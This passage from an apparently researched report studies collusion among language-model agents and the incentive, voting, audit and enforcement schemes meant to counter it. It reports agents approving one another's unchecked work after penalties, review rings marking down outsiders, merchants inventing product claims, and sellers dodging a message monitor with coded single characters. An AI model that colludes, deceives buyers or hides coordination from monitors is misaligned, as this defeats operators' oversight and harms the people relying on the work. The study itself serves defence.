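| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reasons given for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |

Deleting the agents' private reflections had little effect, although signs that the agents are relaxing the rule usually appear there first. Once both agents are accepting each other's work, the rest of the record seems to be enough to keep them doing so. An operator that deletes only the reflections would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

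In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, agents that remembered only their last two episodes stopped accepting together as soon as the reward stopped. Agents that remembered five episodes continued for a few more, then stopped as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Pairs with full memories were still accepting together in 72% of episodes by the end. GPT-6-Luna seems to need some memory of earning points by accepting to keep doing it, since a few later episodes of unrewarded accepting didn't sustain the habit.

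### Letting the log through

The most effective change was making the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, then made one agent's work faulty for three episodes. Across the three models, the other agent accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces of work, and agents with wiped memories accepted none.

Cahyono's test may make the repair look easier than it would be in practice. Its settings describe the delivery of the faulty agent's log as scripted, which suggests that the agent didn't have to choose to send it. Luo and colleagues ran Qwen3.6 in a version of the game where complete logs fitted from the start, but left it to the agents to send them. Even by their more lenient check, the complete log arrived only 63% of the time, and 35% of verdicts were acceptances without it. The operator may therefore need to deliver the logs instead of relying on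 the agents to do so.

### Is this collusion?

It can reasonably be called a sensible workaround. The agents had a rule they couldn't satisfy, their partner was usually right, and they could only accept or reject its work. Rejecting everything would be useless to most operators. Suppose an operator gains 1 credit from each sound piece of work it uses and loses L credits from each faulty one. If 87% of the work is sound, accepting everything is better than rejecting everything when L is below 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7.

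The agents weren't secretive either. In a pilot with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived. An honest "no" would cost its partner 10 points. Agents from colluding pairs had just accepted their partners' work in 50 of 60 verdicts, but none of them lied to protect its partner. They accepted faulty work only 2 of 27 times after the partner had warned that it might be wrong.

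Whether agents that accept one another's work are colluding depends on the definition of collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) argues that agents must communicate, explicitly or implicitly, to collude. Two agents that each relax the rule in private might not qualify. *Colosseum* (2026) measures collusion by how far the agents' actions fall short of the best result for the group's intended objective. If that objective is to get sound work accepted, mutual acceptance could count as less collusive than obeying the rule.

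But the workaround makes sense only if the summaries are useful evidence, and the figures that Luo and colleagues give for untrained Qwen3.6 agents suggest that they aren't. The agents gave 200 verdicts when the log couldn't fit:

| Partner's work | Verdicts | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 174 | 124 | 71% |
| Faulty | 26 | 21 | 81% |

With only 26 faulty pieces, the difference between 71% and 81% means little, but there is no sign that the reviewers could tell good work from bad. This isn't surprising, because an agent will summarize an honest mistake as confidently as a correct answer. The operator would have learned just as much by accepting everything without a review, and would have known that the work was unchecked.

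Cahyono considers the behavior a reasonable adaptation at first, but a problem when it persists. The evidence supports this view. An agent may initially misread an impossible rule, but DeepSeek and Gemini agents kept accepting even after receiving penalty messages that named the violation.

If collusion means coordination that benefits the agents at the operator's expense, the nine pairs that agreed openly fit the definition best. "Mutual rule-breaking" would describe most of the others more accurately, because each agent gained by accepting its partner's work regardless of what the partner did, and many kept accepting when the partner refused. The result is equally bad for an operator that relies on the approvals.

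### Other tasks and larger groups

Cahyono's main results come from one kind of task and from pairs that had colluded within ten episodes. Pairs that take longer to collude might also stop more easily. In a pilot, five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code. Mutual acceptance occurred in 1 of 25 episodes after they were told that the reward had stopped, compared with 12 of 25 after it stopped without notice. The task may therefore affect how persistent the behavior is.

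In the failed pricing pilot, replacing a seller raised prices because newcomers started above the monopoly price. A second market pilot, an auction with five buyers and five sellers, also gave no usable test. All the sellers asked for the same price each hour. Sellers whose memories Cahyono had deleted copied the last price from the public record of trades, so the record substituted for memory.

Larger groups also allow alliances against outsiders, which are clearly collusion. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated conferences in which 50 language-model agents submitted papers and reviewed one another's. Ten of the agents belonged to two rings of five, whose goal was to maximize the ring's acceptances. Members gave their allies top scores in at least 83% of their chances. DeepSeek members also marked down outsiders' papers in 75% to 80% of their chances, compared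 with 12% to 20% for agents outside the rings. When the researchers told the members to count only their own papers toward that goal, they still marked down outsiders' papers 39% of the time. Belonging to a ring seems to have made them more hostile to outsiders than their goal rewarded.

Those agents had been assigned to rings, so the experiment doesn't show that rings would form on their own. This kind of favoritism depends on who reviews whom. In a separate simulation of 10,000 reviewers, which used simple programs instead of language models, a ring of 20 got 0.24% of its papers accepted through collusion when reviewers were assigned at random. When the conference granted 30% of members' requests to review their allies, the share was 71%.

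Random assignment would do much less to reduce the behavior in Shi, Zhang and Yang's game, because an agent that has learned to accept summaries will also accept them from agents it hasn't worked with before.

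## How should credits be awarded so that honest work pays?

The agents in the review game approved work they couldn't check because approving it earned more points than following the rule. An operator who wants honest work has to make it earn more than the alternatives. Four kinds of rules for issuing credits are meant to do this, and each depends on something the operator may not have.

| Rule | What the operator needs | How it fails | Main cost |
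|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay for verified tasks | A check that agents can't fool, and sensible prices | Agents pass the check without doing the work | Useful work that has no check earns nothing |
| Peer votes | Voters who can recognize good work | Agents vote for allies or against rivals | Every voter has to read the work |
| Pay by contribution | What the group would have produced without each agent | Agents register extra names | Many repeat runs |
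| Peer prediction | Several independent reports on the same work | Agents agree on something other than quality | Paying for the same review twice |

### Paying for verified tasks

Fixed pay works best with a check that agents can't tamper with, such as the Energy Society's answer key. The operator doesn't need to know in advance which agents are good, because the bad ones bear the cost of their own failures.

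The operator needs to set rewards at roughly the right level. If an attempt costs an agent 6 credits and succeeds 40% of the time, the agent breaks even at a reward of 6/0.4, or 15 credits. At a flat 10 credits per task, it would do better to skip that task and look for an easier one. Diagon's reward formula adjusts for this, but it needs a record of earlier attempts to estimate the success rate.

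Fixed pay also ignores help that the check can't see, such as the log reading that C did for A in the software example.

### Paying for contribution

One way to measure an agent's contribution is by how much worse the result would have been without that agent. Difference pay awards each agent that amount. Another measure is the Shapley value, which is the average amount an agent adds to the result when agents join the group one at a time, taken over every possible joining order.

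Suppose A or B alone could produce a result worth 10 credits, and together they still produce 10. If A had been absent, B would have produced the same result, so A's difference pay is 0, and B's is 0 for the same reason. The Shapley value instead averages what each agent adds over every order in which they could arrive. The first to arrive adds 10 and the second adds nothing. Each arrives first in half the orders, so each gets 5.

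| What the agents can produce | Difference pay (A, B) | Shapley value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Either alone 10, together 10 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Either alone nothing, together 10 | 10, 10 | 5, 5 |
| A alone 6, B alone nothing, together 10 | 10, 4 | 8, 2 |

Shapley payments always add up to the value of the result. But under difference pay, the operator can end up paying 20 credits for a result worth 10, or paying nobody for a useful one. Paying nobody is dangerous in a society that charges agents to run. If A and B have equal balances, they will run out of credits in the same round, and the operator will lose both agents that could do the job.

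Difference pay, however, gives agents a stronger reason to improve. In the second case, if A raises the joint result from 10 to 12, its difference pay rises by the full 2 credits, but its Shapley value rises by only 1.

The Shapley value also rewards false identities. In the first case, A could register a second name. Each of the three names could then have produced the result alone, so each gets 3.33, and A collects 6.67 instead of 5 for the same work.

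Both methods require the operator to know what would have happened without some of the agents. In a simulation, the operator can rerun the job with one agent left out, but language models rarely behave identically twice, so a single rerun is weak evidence of that agent's contribution. With ten agents, difference pay takes at least ten reruns, while the exact Shapley value requires a result for each of 1,023 possible groups. Averaging over a random sample of orders takes less computation but is less exact. In a live market, the work has already changed things, so the operator can usually only estimate what would have happened. Tomašev and colleagues' plan to pass credit back along a chain of helpers would have the same problem.

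### Votes that can't help the voter

Peer votes avoid these reruns by having agents judge one another's work. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 AI agents answered questions and scored one another's answers. The scores tracked accuracy closely on two standard tests, and on one of them more closely than the agents' scores for their own answers. But visible names, the position of an answer and the severity of the judge also affected the scores. An operator can hide names, shuffle the order of answers and adjust for harsh judges.

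Voters who want to win are harder to deal with. An agent competing for a grant improves its chances by voting for a weak rival instead of a strong one, so barring agents from voting for themselves isn't enough. Impartial selection rules remove this incentive by ensuring that an agent's vote can't affect its own chance of winning.

*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) proved that a rule under which agents' votes can't affect their own chances of winning can't guarantee a reasonably popular winner without using chance. For example, suppose there are only two agents, A and B, who vote for each other, and the rule picks A. If B withdraws its vote, B's chance of winning can't change, so A still wins, even though the only remaining vote is for B.

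Random rules do better. One of them randomly splits the agents into two groups and picks winners from each group using only the other group's votes. On average, the winners have at least a quarter as many votes as the most popular agents. Using more groups brings this share close to 100% when there are many winners.

Another rule, which picks a single winner, goes through the agents in random order and keeps track of a current leader. The next agent takes the lead if it has more votes than the leader, counting only votes from agents that the rule has already passed over and that can therefore no longer win. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, report that on average the winner has at least half as many votes as the most popular agent. No impartial rule can guarantee more if agents may vote for as many others as they like. An impartial rule will therefore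 sometimes give a grant to a less popular agent.

Cembrano and colleagues show that a forecast of which agent will be most popular can help, perhaps made by a language model that has no vote. If each agent casts one vote, their rule picks the most popular agent when the forecast is right. When the forecast is wrong, the agent it picks still has, on average, at least half as many votes as the most popular one. They are partly responding to proposals that AI systems vote on whether to destroy others that seem misaligned. An agent at risk in such a vote has a reason to accuse another, and Emergence World's votes to delete an agent had no protection against this.

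Impartial rules don't stop blocs like the four agents that took turns winning a grant. B votes for A because it expects A to return the favor later, not to improve its own chances in that round. Splitting the voters doesn't help much either. If the operator divides ten agents into two random groups of five, a bloc of four will have members in both groups 95% of the time, and they can vote for one another across groups.

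Alon and colleagues also considered rules under which no group of agents can all gain by voting dishonestly. With ten agents and one winner, no such rule can guarantee that the winner has, on average, more than a ninth as many votes as the most popular agent. Picking the winner at random guarantees a tenth. The definition also covers only a single vote, so it doesn't rule out blocs whose members take turns winning, because most of them gain in later votes. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) accepts that existing impartial methods can't handle groups, and tries to detect the groups instead.

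Blocs are harder to form when agents can trade favors only with certain others. In the simulated conferences of *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), reviewers can trade favors only if their expertise fits one another's papers. Some willing reviewers therefore find no partner, and larger rings form less often. This restriction is absent in a credit society where anyone can vote for anyone.

### Scoring reports against other reports

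When nobody can check whether a report is true, peer prediction awards an agent credits according to how well its report predicts that of another agent that looked at the same thing. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), Miller and colleagues showed in 2005 that honesty can be an equilibrium under such a rule, even if the truth is never revealed. The agents must share initial beliefs, and what one agent sees must carry information about what the other sees.

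That second condition is easy to break by accident. *Theorist Toolbox* describes an attempt to design such a scheme for honest grading with AI tools for economic research. The scheme scored each grader against a number that was independent of what the grader had seen, so it couldn't reward honesty, and the tool's internal reviewer rejected it.

Rewarding two reviewers just for agreeing doesn't work, because they can both approve everything without reading it. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) studies a method that addresses this by comparing their verdicts across several pieces of work. In a simple version, two reviewers earn a credit if they agree about the same post, and lose a credit if one's verdict on that post matches the other's verdict on a different post.

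Suppose 80% of posts are sound, and each reviewer who reads a post judges it correctly 90% of the time, independently of the other. The table shows what each reviewer earns on average.

| What both reviewers do | Agree on the same post | Agree on different posts | Credits earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and report honestly | 82% | 62% | 0.20 |
| Always say "sound" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Read, then report the opposite | 82% | 62% | 0.20 |
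| Say "sound" if the post is long (half are) | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The rule removes the gain from approving everything, but reporting the opposite earns as many credits as reporting honestly. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that a large class of such rules can't avoid this. The operator can detect swapped labels by including a few posts of known quality, so this isn't a serious problem in practice.

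Judging posts by length is much more worrying, since it earns two and a half times as much as honest reading and takes almost no effort. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* mentions the general problem that agents may do better by coordinating on an unintended signal. Copies of one language model could do this without communicating, because they may share a preference for long or confident answers. Using different models would help only if they don't share that preference.

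The experiments with people aren't encouraging. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 study in which people recruited online played a simple peer-prediction game and quickly coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more. People who received fixed pay, and so had no financial reason to be honest, answered more truthfully. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that the task took little effort and that nobody had told the participants about the honest equilibrium. Fixed pay might do worse when honest reporting takes more effort.

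Newer designs reduce some of these problems. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes a market in which agents make predictions one after another. If they all give the same uninformative report, the agents paid by the market's scoring rule earn nothing, except for the first. This behavior is still an equilibrium, but an unattractive one.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. One model answers a question, and another model, the "expert", uses that answer to predict a third model's answer. The first model earns more if its answer improves the prediction. The idea is that a model that solves a hard problem can often help the expert guess where others will go wrong, while a model that gets the problem wrong is less help in predicting a better-informed model's answer. This is a promising way to compare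 answers, but it requires at least three model runs, and a credit society would also have to stop the models from colluding on their answers.

### How often to check, and how much to fine

An operator who can check some of the work doesn't have to check all of it. Suppose a false claim gains an agent g credits unless the operator audits it, which happens with probability p. An audited liar loses the gain and pays a fine F. On average, the lie earns

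(1 − p)g − pF,

so it doesn't pay if

F > g(1 − p)/p.

Suppose a false claim earns 1 credit unless it is audited, and the operator audits 10% of claims. The fine must then exceed 9 credits for false claims to lose credits on average. But an agent that holds 3 credits can't lose more than 3. The audit rate p must exceed g/(g + F), where g is the gain from a false claim and F is the fine, so the operator has to audit more than 25% of that agent's claims.

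| Credits the agent can lose | Audit rate must exceed (for a gain of 1 credit) |
|---|---|
| 0 | No rate is enough |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |

The poorest agents are therefore the hardest to deter. These rates work only if an audit always catches a lie. If audits catch only half of lies, a 10% audit rate works like a 5% rate, and the fine has to rise from 9 credits to 19. A mistaken fine of 9 credits could also shut down an honest agent.

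The operator can instead require a deposit before the agent makes the claim. An agent that deposits 9 credits has 9 credits to lose, whatever else it has spent or sent to another agent. But an honest agent may not have 9 credits. Emergence World's agents start with 3, so a deposit of 9 would exclude all of them.

One way around this is to let newcomers build a deposit from their earnings. Suppose each job pays 1 credit and the operator withholds the pay for the first nine jobs. The agent has no deposit to lose on its first job, 1 credit on its second and 9 on its tenth, so the operator needs to audit the first job 100% of the time, the second 50% and so on down to 10% for the tenth. That comes to about three audits in the first ten jobs, only about two more than at a steady 10%. The agent has to wait for its pay, and if it has to cover running costs, it will need a small allowance in the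 meantime.

Each open claim needs its own deposit. If an agent could back ten false claims with a single deposit of 9 credits, it would on average keep 9 credits from the claims that escaped audit and lose about 5.9 from the deposit, for a profit of 3.1. Alternatively, the operator could audit everything an agent has submitted as soon as one of its claims turns out to be false.

All of this assumes that agents compare the odds, but language models may not. Penalties had little effect on many of the agents that had already learned to approve each other's work.

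### When complaints are the only evidence

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* tests a penalty, based only on buyers' complaints, for sellers that the platform can't audit. In its simulation, 30 language-model merchants write product listings based on real catalogs. Each merchant sees its rivals' listings but only some of a product's true features, and it can add any claim to its own listing.

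The merchants stood to gain from lying, because language-model buyers nearly always preferred a listing with false claims to an honest one. Even when told to be honest, merchants under competitive pressure invented 63% to 80% of the features they added.

Some complaints come from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. The platform lowers a merchant's reputation by

c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ),

where r is the merchant's current reputation from 0 to 1, D is its complaint rate, and c sets the overall strength. The platform ignores complaints up to the level τ, which is about 7.5% here, so that honest merchants don't suffer for mistaken ones. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty 4.6 times as strong at the top reputation as at the bottom. The reason is that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully and so complain less about the same lie.

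Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, but only 89% when the platform counted every complaint. They kept 96% under three standard reputation systems. The rule also gave buyers the best overall result of the methods tested, partly because merchants with bad reputations sold less.

But the penalty by itself barely changed how much merchants lied. They lied less when they received a short note after their reputation had fallen. The note described their last change as hurting them and included the instruction "Reverse that specific change this round". When the note did not stay in memory, merchants began lying again as their reputations recovered. A version that stayed in memory cut the share of invented features by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

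The paper concludes that merchants became honest out of self-interest and not because they were following an instruction, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this. Other merchants received a note at the same moments, but it gave general advice about organizing their listings and didn't tell them to undo anything. A test that separates the two explanations would give merchants whose reputation hadn't fallen the same instruction as those whose reputation had. In practice, a penalty works much better if the operator also tells the agent what to change.

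The operator can add such notes only to agents it runs. In an open market, other people's merchants would face only the penalty, which protects buyers mainly by reducing the liars' sales. The allowance for mistaken complaints could also encourage merchants to keep their lying just below the limit. Merchants told to try this lied far too much and lost their reputations, but a perfectly rational merchant could lie a little without being penalized.

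The experiment didn't test colluding merchants or reputations across several platforms. Rivals might file false complaints, for example, or a merchant with a ruined reputation might return under a new name.

### What credits should buy

Even a good issuance rule will sometimes pay the wrong agent, and the harm depends on what credits can buy. In the software example, B finished round 2 with 22 of the society's 46 credits after deleting tests. If each credit were a vote, B would have 48% of the votes on whether to stop paying for deleted tests, and one more round like the last would give it a majority.

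A milder system charges more for each extra vote, so that v votes cost v² credits. A and B could then afford four votes each, and C could afford two. But B could get 22 votes by registering 22 names and giving each of them one credit. The safest choice is one vote per agent, with the operator controlling who counts as an agent, but this gives a useless agent as much say as a useful one. Under Emergence World's constitution, by contrast, agents without tangible results lose their influence over how the town shares out its resources, at least on paper.

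Agents can still pay one another for votes. A secret ballot would make this harder, because the buyer couldn't tell whether the seller had voted as promised. But it would also make voting blocs harder for honest agents to spot.

It is harder to decide whether agents should have to spend credits to keep running. Charging them removes wasteful agents, but it can also give an agent on its last credit a very strong reason to lie. The lie could keep it running and so preserve everything it might earn later, while a fine can take almost nothing from it. The audit condition fails for such an agent unless the operator checks nearly everything it does.

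The operator could cover basic running costs and let agents spend credits on extras, such as more computing or priority in a queue. In the software example, covering all three agents would cost 12 credits a round. The operator would then need another way to remove useless agents, such as regular reviews of their work, and would have to stop anyone from registering extra names to collect the allowance. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that a unique person stands behind an agent before it gets certain allocations. The operator may not lose much by removing the threat of shutdown, since there is little evidence that it makes language models work harder.

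For shared resources such as computing time, Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions in which every user's agent gets the same budget. Ideally, no user would then prefer another's purchases and leftover credits to their own. Renewing the budgets regularly would keep an agent that cheated early from dominating every later auction. But if old balances expire, agents have less reason to earn more credits than they can use now, and a more capable agent may still bid better with the same budget.

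### What the software should block

Some acts are so harmful that the operator shouldn't rely on incentives to prevent them. The software in Emergence World blocks agents from voting unless they are at the town hall. But it also gives every agent a tool for stealing credits, and only the prompt and the tool's description discourage its use. Akkil and colleagues included the tool to see what agents would do, but most operators have no such reason to offer it.

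Akkil and colleagues argue that a prohibition in a prompt depends on the model's training and can fail under pressure, whereas a runtime gate makes the act impossible. Gates suit acts that are clearly wrong and that software can recognize, but every gate has a drawback.

| Act | Runtime gate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taking another agent's credits | Every transfer needs the owner's approval | The operator needs a separate process to recover stolen credits |
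| Changing a balance | Only the ledger program can write to the ledger | A person has to correct bookkeeping errors |
| Deleting a test that affects one's own pay | Somebody else must approve changes to tests | Fixing a faulty test takes longer |
| Approving work without evidence | Approval stays locked until the evidence arrives | Work stops if the evidence can't get through |
| Running several identities | The operator issues every identity | Newcomers have to wait and give up some privacy |

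In the review game, a gate on approvals would have stopped all work, but the operator would have discovered in the first episode that the rule was impossible to follow.

A gate also has to cover every route to the same act. Removing the theft tool does little if an agent can write to the database directly, as one did in Emergence AI's second study. Some gates are also weaker than they look because they depend on a reviewer's judgment. Before an Emergence World agent can add a new tool to the town, another language model must inspect the code for bugs and security problems. No agent can skip this step, but the reviewer may misjudge the code.

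Gates are least useful against harm done through ordinary messages. An agent can use the same message tool to ask for help honestly, lie about being poor or offer to buy a vote, and blocking messages would also stop useful cooperation. The software could expose false claims of poverty by attaching the sender's actual balance to every request for credits. But agents would then learn more about one another's finances, which could make collusion easier.

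## What prevents or breaks up collusion?

The easiest remedy for collusion is to forbid it in the prompt. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared such a rule with one that software enforces. They used Lin and colleagues' market, where two firms each decide how much to make of two goods and can profit by dividing the goods between them.

The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed ones. Some firms had no rule against collusion. Others had fixed text in the prompt that prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market or restricting production. The rest faced fines. Each condition had 90 runs.

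### How the enforced rule works

The enforced version starts from a governance graph, a public file that lists every status a firm can have and every permitted move between statuses. Each round, a program called the Oracle checks for firms that change output together, keep their output suspiciously similar, dominate the market for a good, or concentrate on one good. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model. When a firm's conduct crosses these thresholds, the Oracle opens a case, and a second program, the Controller, makes one of the permitted moves.

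| Status | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | – |
| Warning | Public notice | Expires |
| Fined | Loses 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | Stop dividing the market |
| Suspended | Can't produce for several rounds | Expires |

A firm also earns a token after two clean rounds, which lowers its fine by one level. A log that nobody can edit records each case, the evidence, the change of status and the rule that allowed it. It also stores a digital fingerprint of the graph, so an auditor can tell which version of the rules applied.

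The fines follow the same logic as audits. Collusion stops paying when

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that the software catches it, S is the expected loss from the sanctions and Δπ is the extra profit per round. Dividing this market brings each firm 356 more per round than competing. The lowest fine takes 630 of a firm's 1,800 profit, so one such fine outweighs one round's gain if the software catches the firm at least 57% of the time. At the highest fine, 20% is enough.

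| | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings. The rule in the prompt helped with Grok, whose score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The threat of sanctions alone was seldom enough, since 81 of the 90 governed runs involved at least one sanction. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

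Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that a written prohibition doesn't stop agents that have a reason to break it, but real consequences do. However, the fined firms also got a notice every round with their status and the advice "Diversify across commodities". Among the merchants who lied in their product listings, a penalty did little until they got a note explaining what to change, so the notices may account for much of the effect here too. A run with notices but no fines would help to settle this.

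The collusion score also leaves out prices. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of each good. Both prices are then 70, the same as if the firms had divided the market, and each firm earns 1,500 instead of the 1,444 it would earn by competing. The Oracle might notice their identical output, but their collusion score would be 0. Total profit fell by 16% under enforcement, but part of that drop was the fines, so it isn't clear how much buyers gained.

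### What a ban on specializing costs

Some specialization is useful in this market, because each firm makes one of the goods more cheaply than its rival does. The market's equations give the following values per round:

| | Firms compete in both goods | Each makes one good and restricts output | Each makes one good without restricting output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 63.3 | 70 | 63.3 |
| Gain to buyers | 2,689 | 1,800 | 2,689 |
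| Profit of both firms | 2,889 | 3,600 | 3,422 |
| Total | 5,578 | 5,400 | 6,111 |

Forcing the firms to compete in both goods gives buyers 889 more, but the total rises by only 178, because each firm now makes about 27 units that its rival could make more cheaply. Everyone would do better if the firms specialized and kept output high. The firms have no reason to do that on their own, but in many credit societies an operator sets prices and can allow specialization while preventing overcharging.

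In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) warn that harsh sanctions can deter agents from legitimate cooperation. They also describe an experiment in which collusion between Q-learning programs that set prices on rival platforms fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. But language models don't learn from penalties in this direct way.

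### Watching and limiting messages

Firms couldn't talk in the market with fines, but *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested a market where sellers could send one another a message every round. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded for 30 rounds. Each unit cost a seller 80 and was worth 100 to a buyer, so a price of 90 split the gain evenly.

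In some sessions, the prompt warned sellers that colluding would cost them their license, and another language model scored their messages for collusion. Once that model gave the top score, every seller could send only five characters per message after that. Other sessions added a note from the seller's chief executive threatening to decommission the agent if it didn't maintain healthy profit margins.

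| Sellers (all GPT-4.1) | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Rough number of trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can send messages | 90.5 | 451 | 43 |
| Can't send messages | 87.7 | 613 | 79 |
| Messages, with monitoring | 86.2 | 365 | 58 |
| Messages, with the executive's threat | 96.3 | 378 | 23 |
| Messages, with both | 96.2 | 450 | 28 |

The number of trades, out of a possible 150, is estimated by dividing total profit by the average margin. With monitoring, the price fell by about 4, to roughly where it was when sellers couldn't talk. The experiment doesn't show whether the warning, the monitoring or the message limit lowered the price, because all three were introduced at once.

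Sellers kept trying to collude after the limit took effect. They sent single characters such as "~" and "↓", which could mean "hold the price" and "lower it". One seller planned to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

Monitoring made no difference once the executive had threatened the sellers. This is a bad sign for credit societies whose prompts warn agents that they will be deleted if they run out of credits. However, Agrawal and colleagues note that each seller may have independently refused to lower its price.

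Removing the sellers' channel seems the better option in this market, where trades were more frequent without it and sellers of heavy metals have little to tell one another that would help buyers. But agents that fix software do have information to share that would help buyers, and in the Energy Society, agents chose the same question much more often when they had no discussion.

### Paying agents to report one another

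*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding agents for reporting the groups they collude with. It covers AI agents that control physical machines, such as robots and vehicles, where an operator may not recognize collusion until the damage is done. Every agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins. If one member of a group reports the others for colluding and the report holds up, the others lose their deposits and the reporter gets a reward from that money. The reporter also has to put down a second deposit, which it loses if the accusation is false.

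Suppose A and B share bug fixes at the inflated price of 10 credits, earning 4 credits each per round, and each values a credit next round at 0.8 of a credit now. The arrangement is worth 4/(1 − 0.8), or 20 credits, to A, so A gains by reporting B only if the reward is more than 20 credits. If the reward comes from B's deposit, every agent has to deposit more than 20 credits to join, which would shut out most newcomers.

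Colluders can also discourage betrayal by requiring deposits. If A and B each put down 10 credits, which a traitor forfeits, the reward for reporting has to exceed 30 credits. Liu and colleagues anticipate this and protect reporters with a ring signature, which proves that a message came from a member of a group without revealing which one. This gives little protection when only two agents are colluding, because B knows that it didn't send the report, so A must have.

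The deposit on reports also doesn't stop an agent from making money from true reports. A could collude for a while and then report B, or talk B into colluding just to collect the reward. Idowu and colleagues suggest paying the most for early reports, which would at least discourage waiting.

*Breaking the Secret* reports that in simulated and physical tests, the scheme brought performance close to that of a group without collusion, at a cost of about $0.30 for the program that handles the payments. The theory behind the scheme assumes rational agents, but many language models in the review game kept approving each other's work when doing so was no longer profitable.

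It is also unclear what an agent could report when nobody has made an agreement. Idowu and colleagues expect rewards for self-reporting to work especially well against tacit collusion. But an agent that has only watched its rival's prices knows little that the operator can't see in the ledger. It could hand over its own private plans for avoiding a price war, but these wouldn't prove anything about the rival. Rewards for reporting seem better suited to explicit deals, and even there they could make honest agents wary of sharing plans with a partner that might profit from accusing them.

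### One seller that ignores threats

Tacit collusion depends on agents fearing retaliation, so a seller that ignores threats can disrupt it. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) analyzes what happens when one participant adopts a no-regret strategy.

A seller's regret is the profit it would have made with the best single price, given what its rivals actually charged, minus the profit it did make. Over T rounds,

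regret = max over p of Σ profit(p, rivals' prices) − Σ actual profit.

A strategy is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Suppose A always charges 10 for a bug fix and B matches it, making an average of 4 credits a round. B would have made 7 a round by always charging 9, so its regret stays at 3 per round. So a no-regret seller can't keep sharing the work at 10. This calculation holds A's past prices fixed, which leaves out the price war that undercutting might have started.

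In Collina and colleagues' model, N sellers compete for one buyer, costs are zero and the highest possible price is 1. The AI sellers start in an equilibrium that may keep the price at 1. Then one seller in the lower-earning half switches to a no-regret strategy, while the others keep their old strategies, including their threats.

That seller was earning at most 2/N, because at least half the sellers earned as much as it did and all the sellers together earn at most 1. Since the original arrangement was an equilibrium, switching can't earn it noticeably more. Prices must therefore have fallen, because if its rivals' prices had stayed high, some fixed price just below theirs would have earned it much more, and a no-regret seller has to earn about as much as that fixed price would have.

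Collina and colleagues prove that the price falls at least in proportion to (1 + ln N)/N, and they construct a case where it falls no further than this:

| Sellers | Price that can survive one no-regret seller |
|---|---|
| 2 | 85% of the maximum |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 100 | 6% |

One no-regret seller does little against collusion in a small market. Several work much better, whatever strategies the other sellers use. Over a long enough run, two no-regret sellers keep the price to at most 74% of the maximum, three to at most 41% and five to at most 9%.

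The result also depends on which seller switches. If the highest-earning seller switches, the price can stay near the maximum. The same can happen if the other agents know about the no-regret seller and choose new strategies to suit it, because they are no longer committed to punishing it. Language models that read the price history every round might well adjust this way.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for two sellers. If one commits to a no-regret program and the other then looks for the most profitable way to price against it, both can profit from prices well above the competitive level without either threatening the other. The paper cites earlier proofs that prices become competitive if both sellers meet a stricter condition, called no swap regret. It requires that a seller also couldn't have gained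 by consistently replacing one price with another, such as charging 8 every time it charged 9.

An operator could run a no-regret program as an extra seller if the program could do the work it sold. The program might need a subsidy if it had to pay running costs. It would also disrupt useful cooperation as readily as it would disrupt a cartel. For example, when two Energy Society agents take turns at the 500-energy question, each averages 350. If one agent chose that question every time while its partner kept taking turns, it would average 375. A no-regret agent would therefore stop taking turns, and the operator would often get one answer instead of two.

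### Changing who deals with whom

An operator can also make collusion harder by changing the market. Adding sellers eventually lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiments. Idowu and colleagues give a human example from France, where three mobile phone companies avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered the market in 2012. The three then launched cheap brands of their own.

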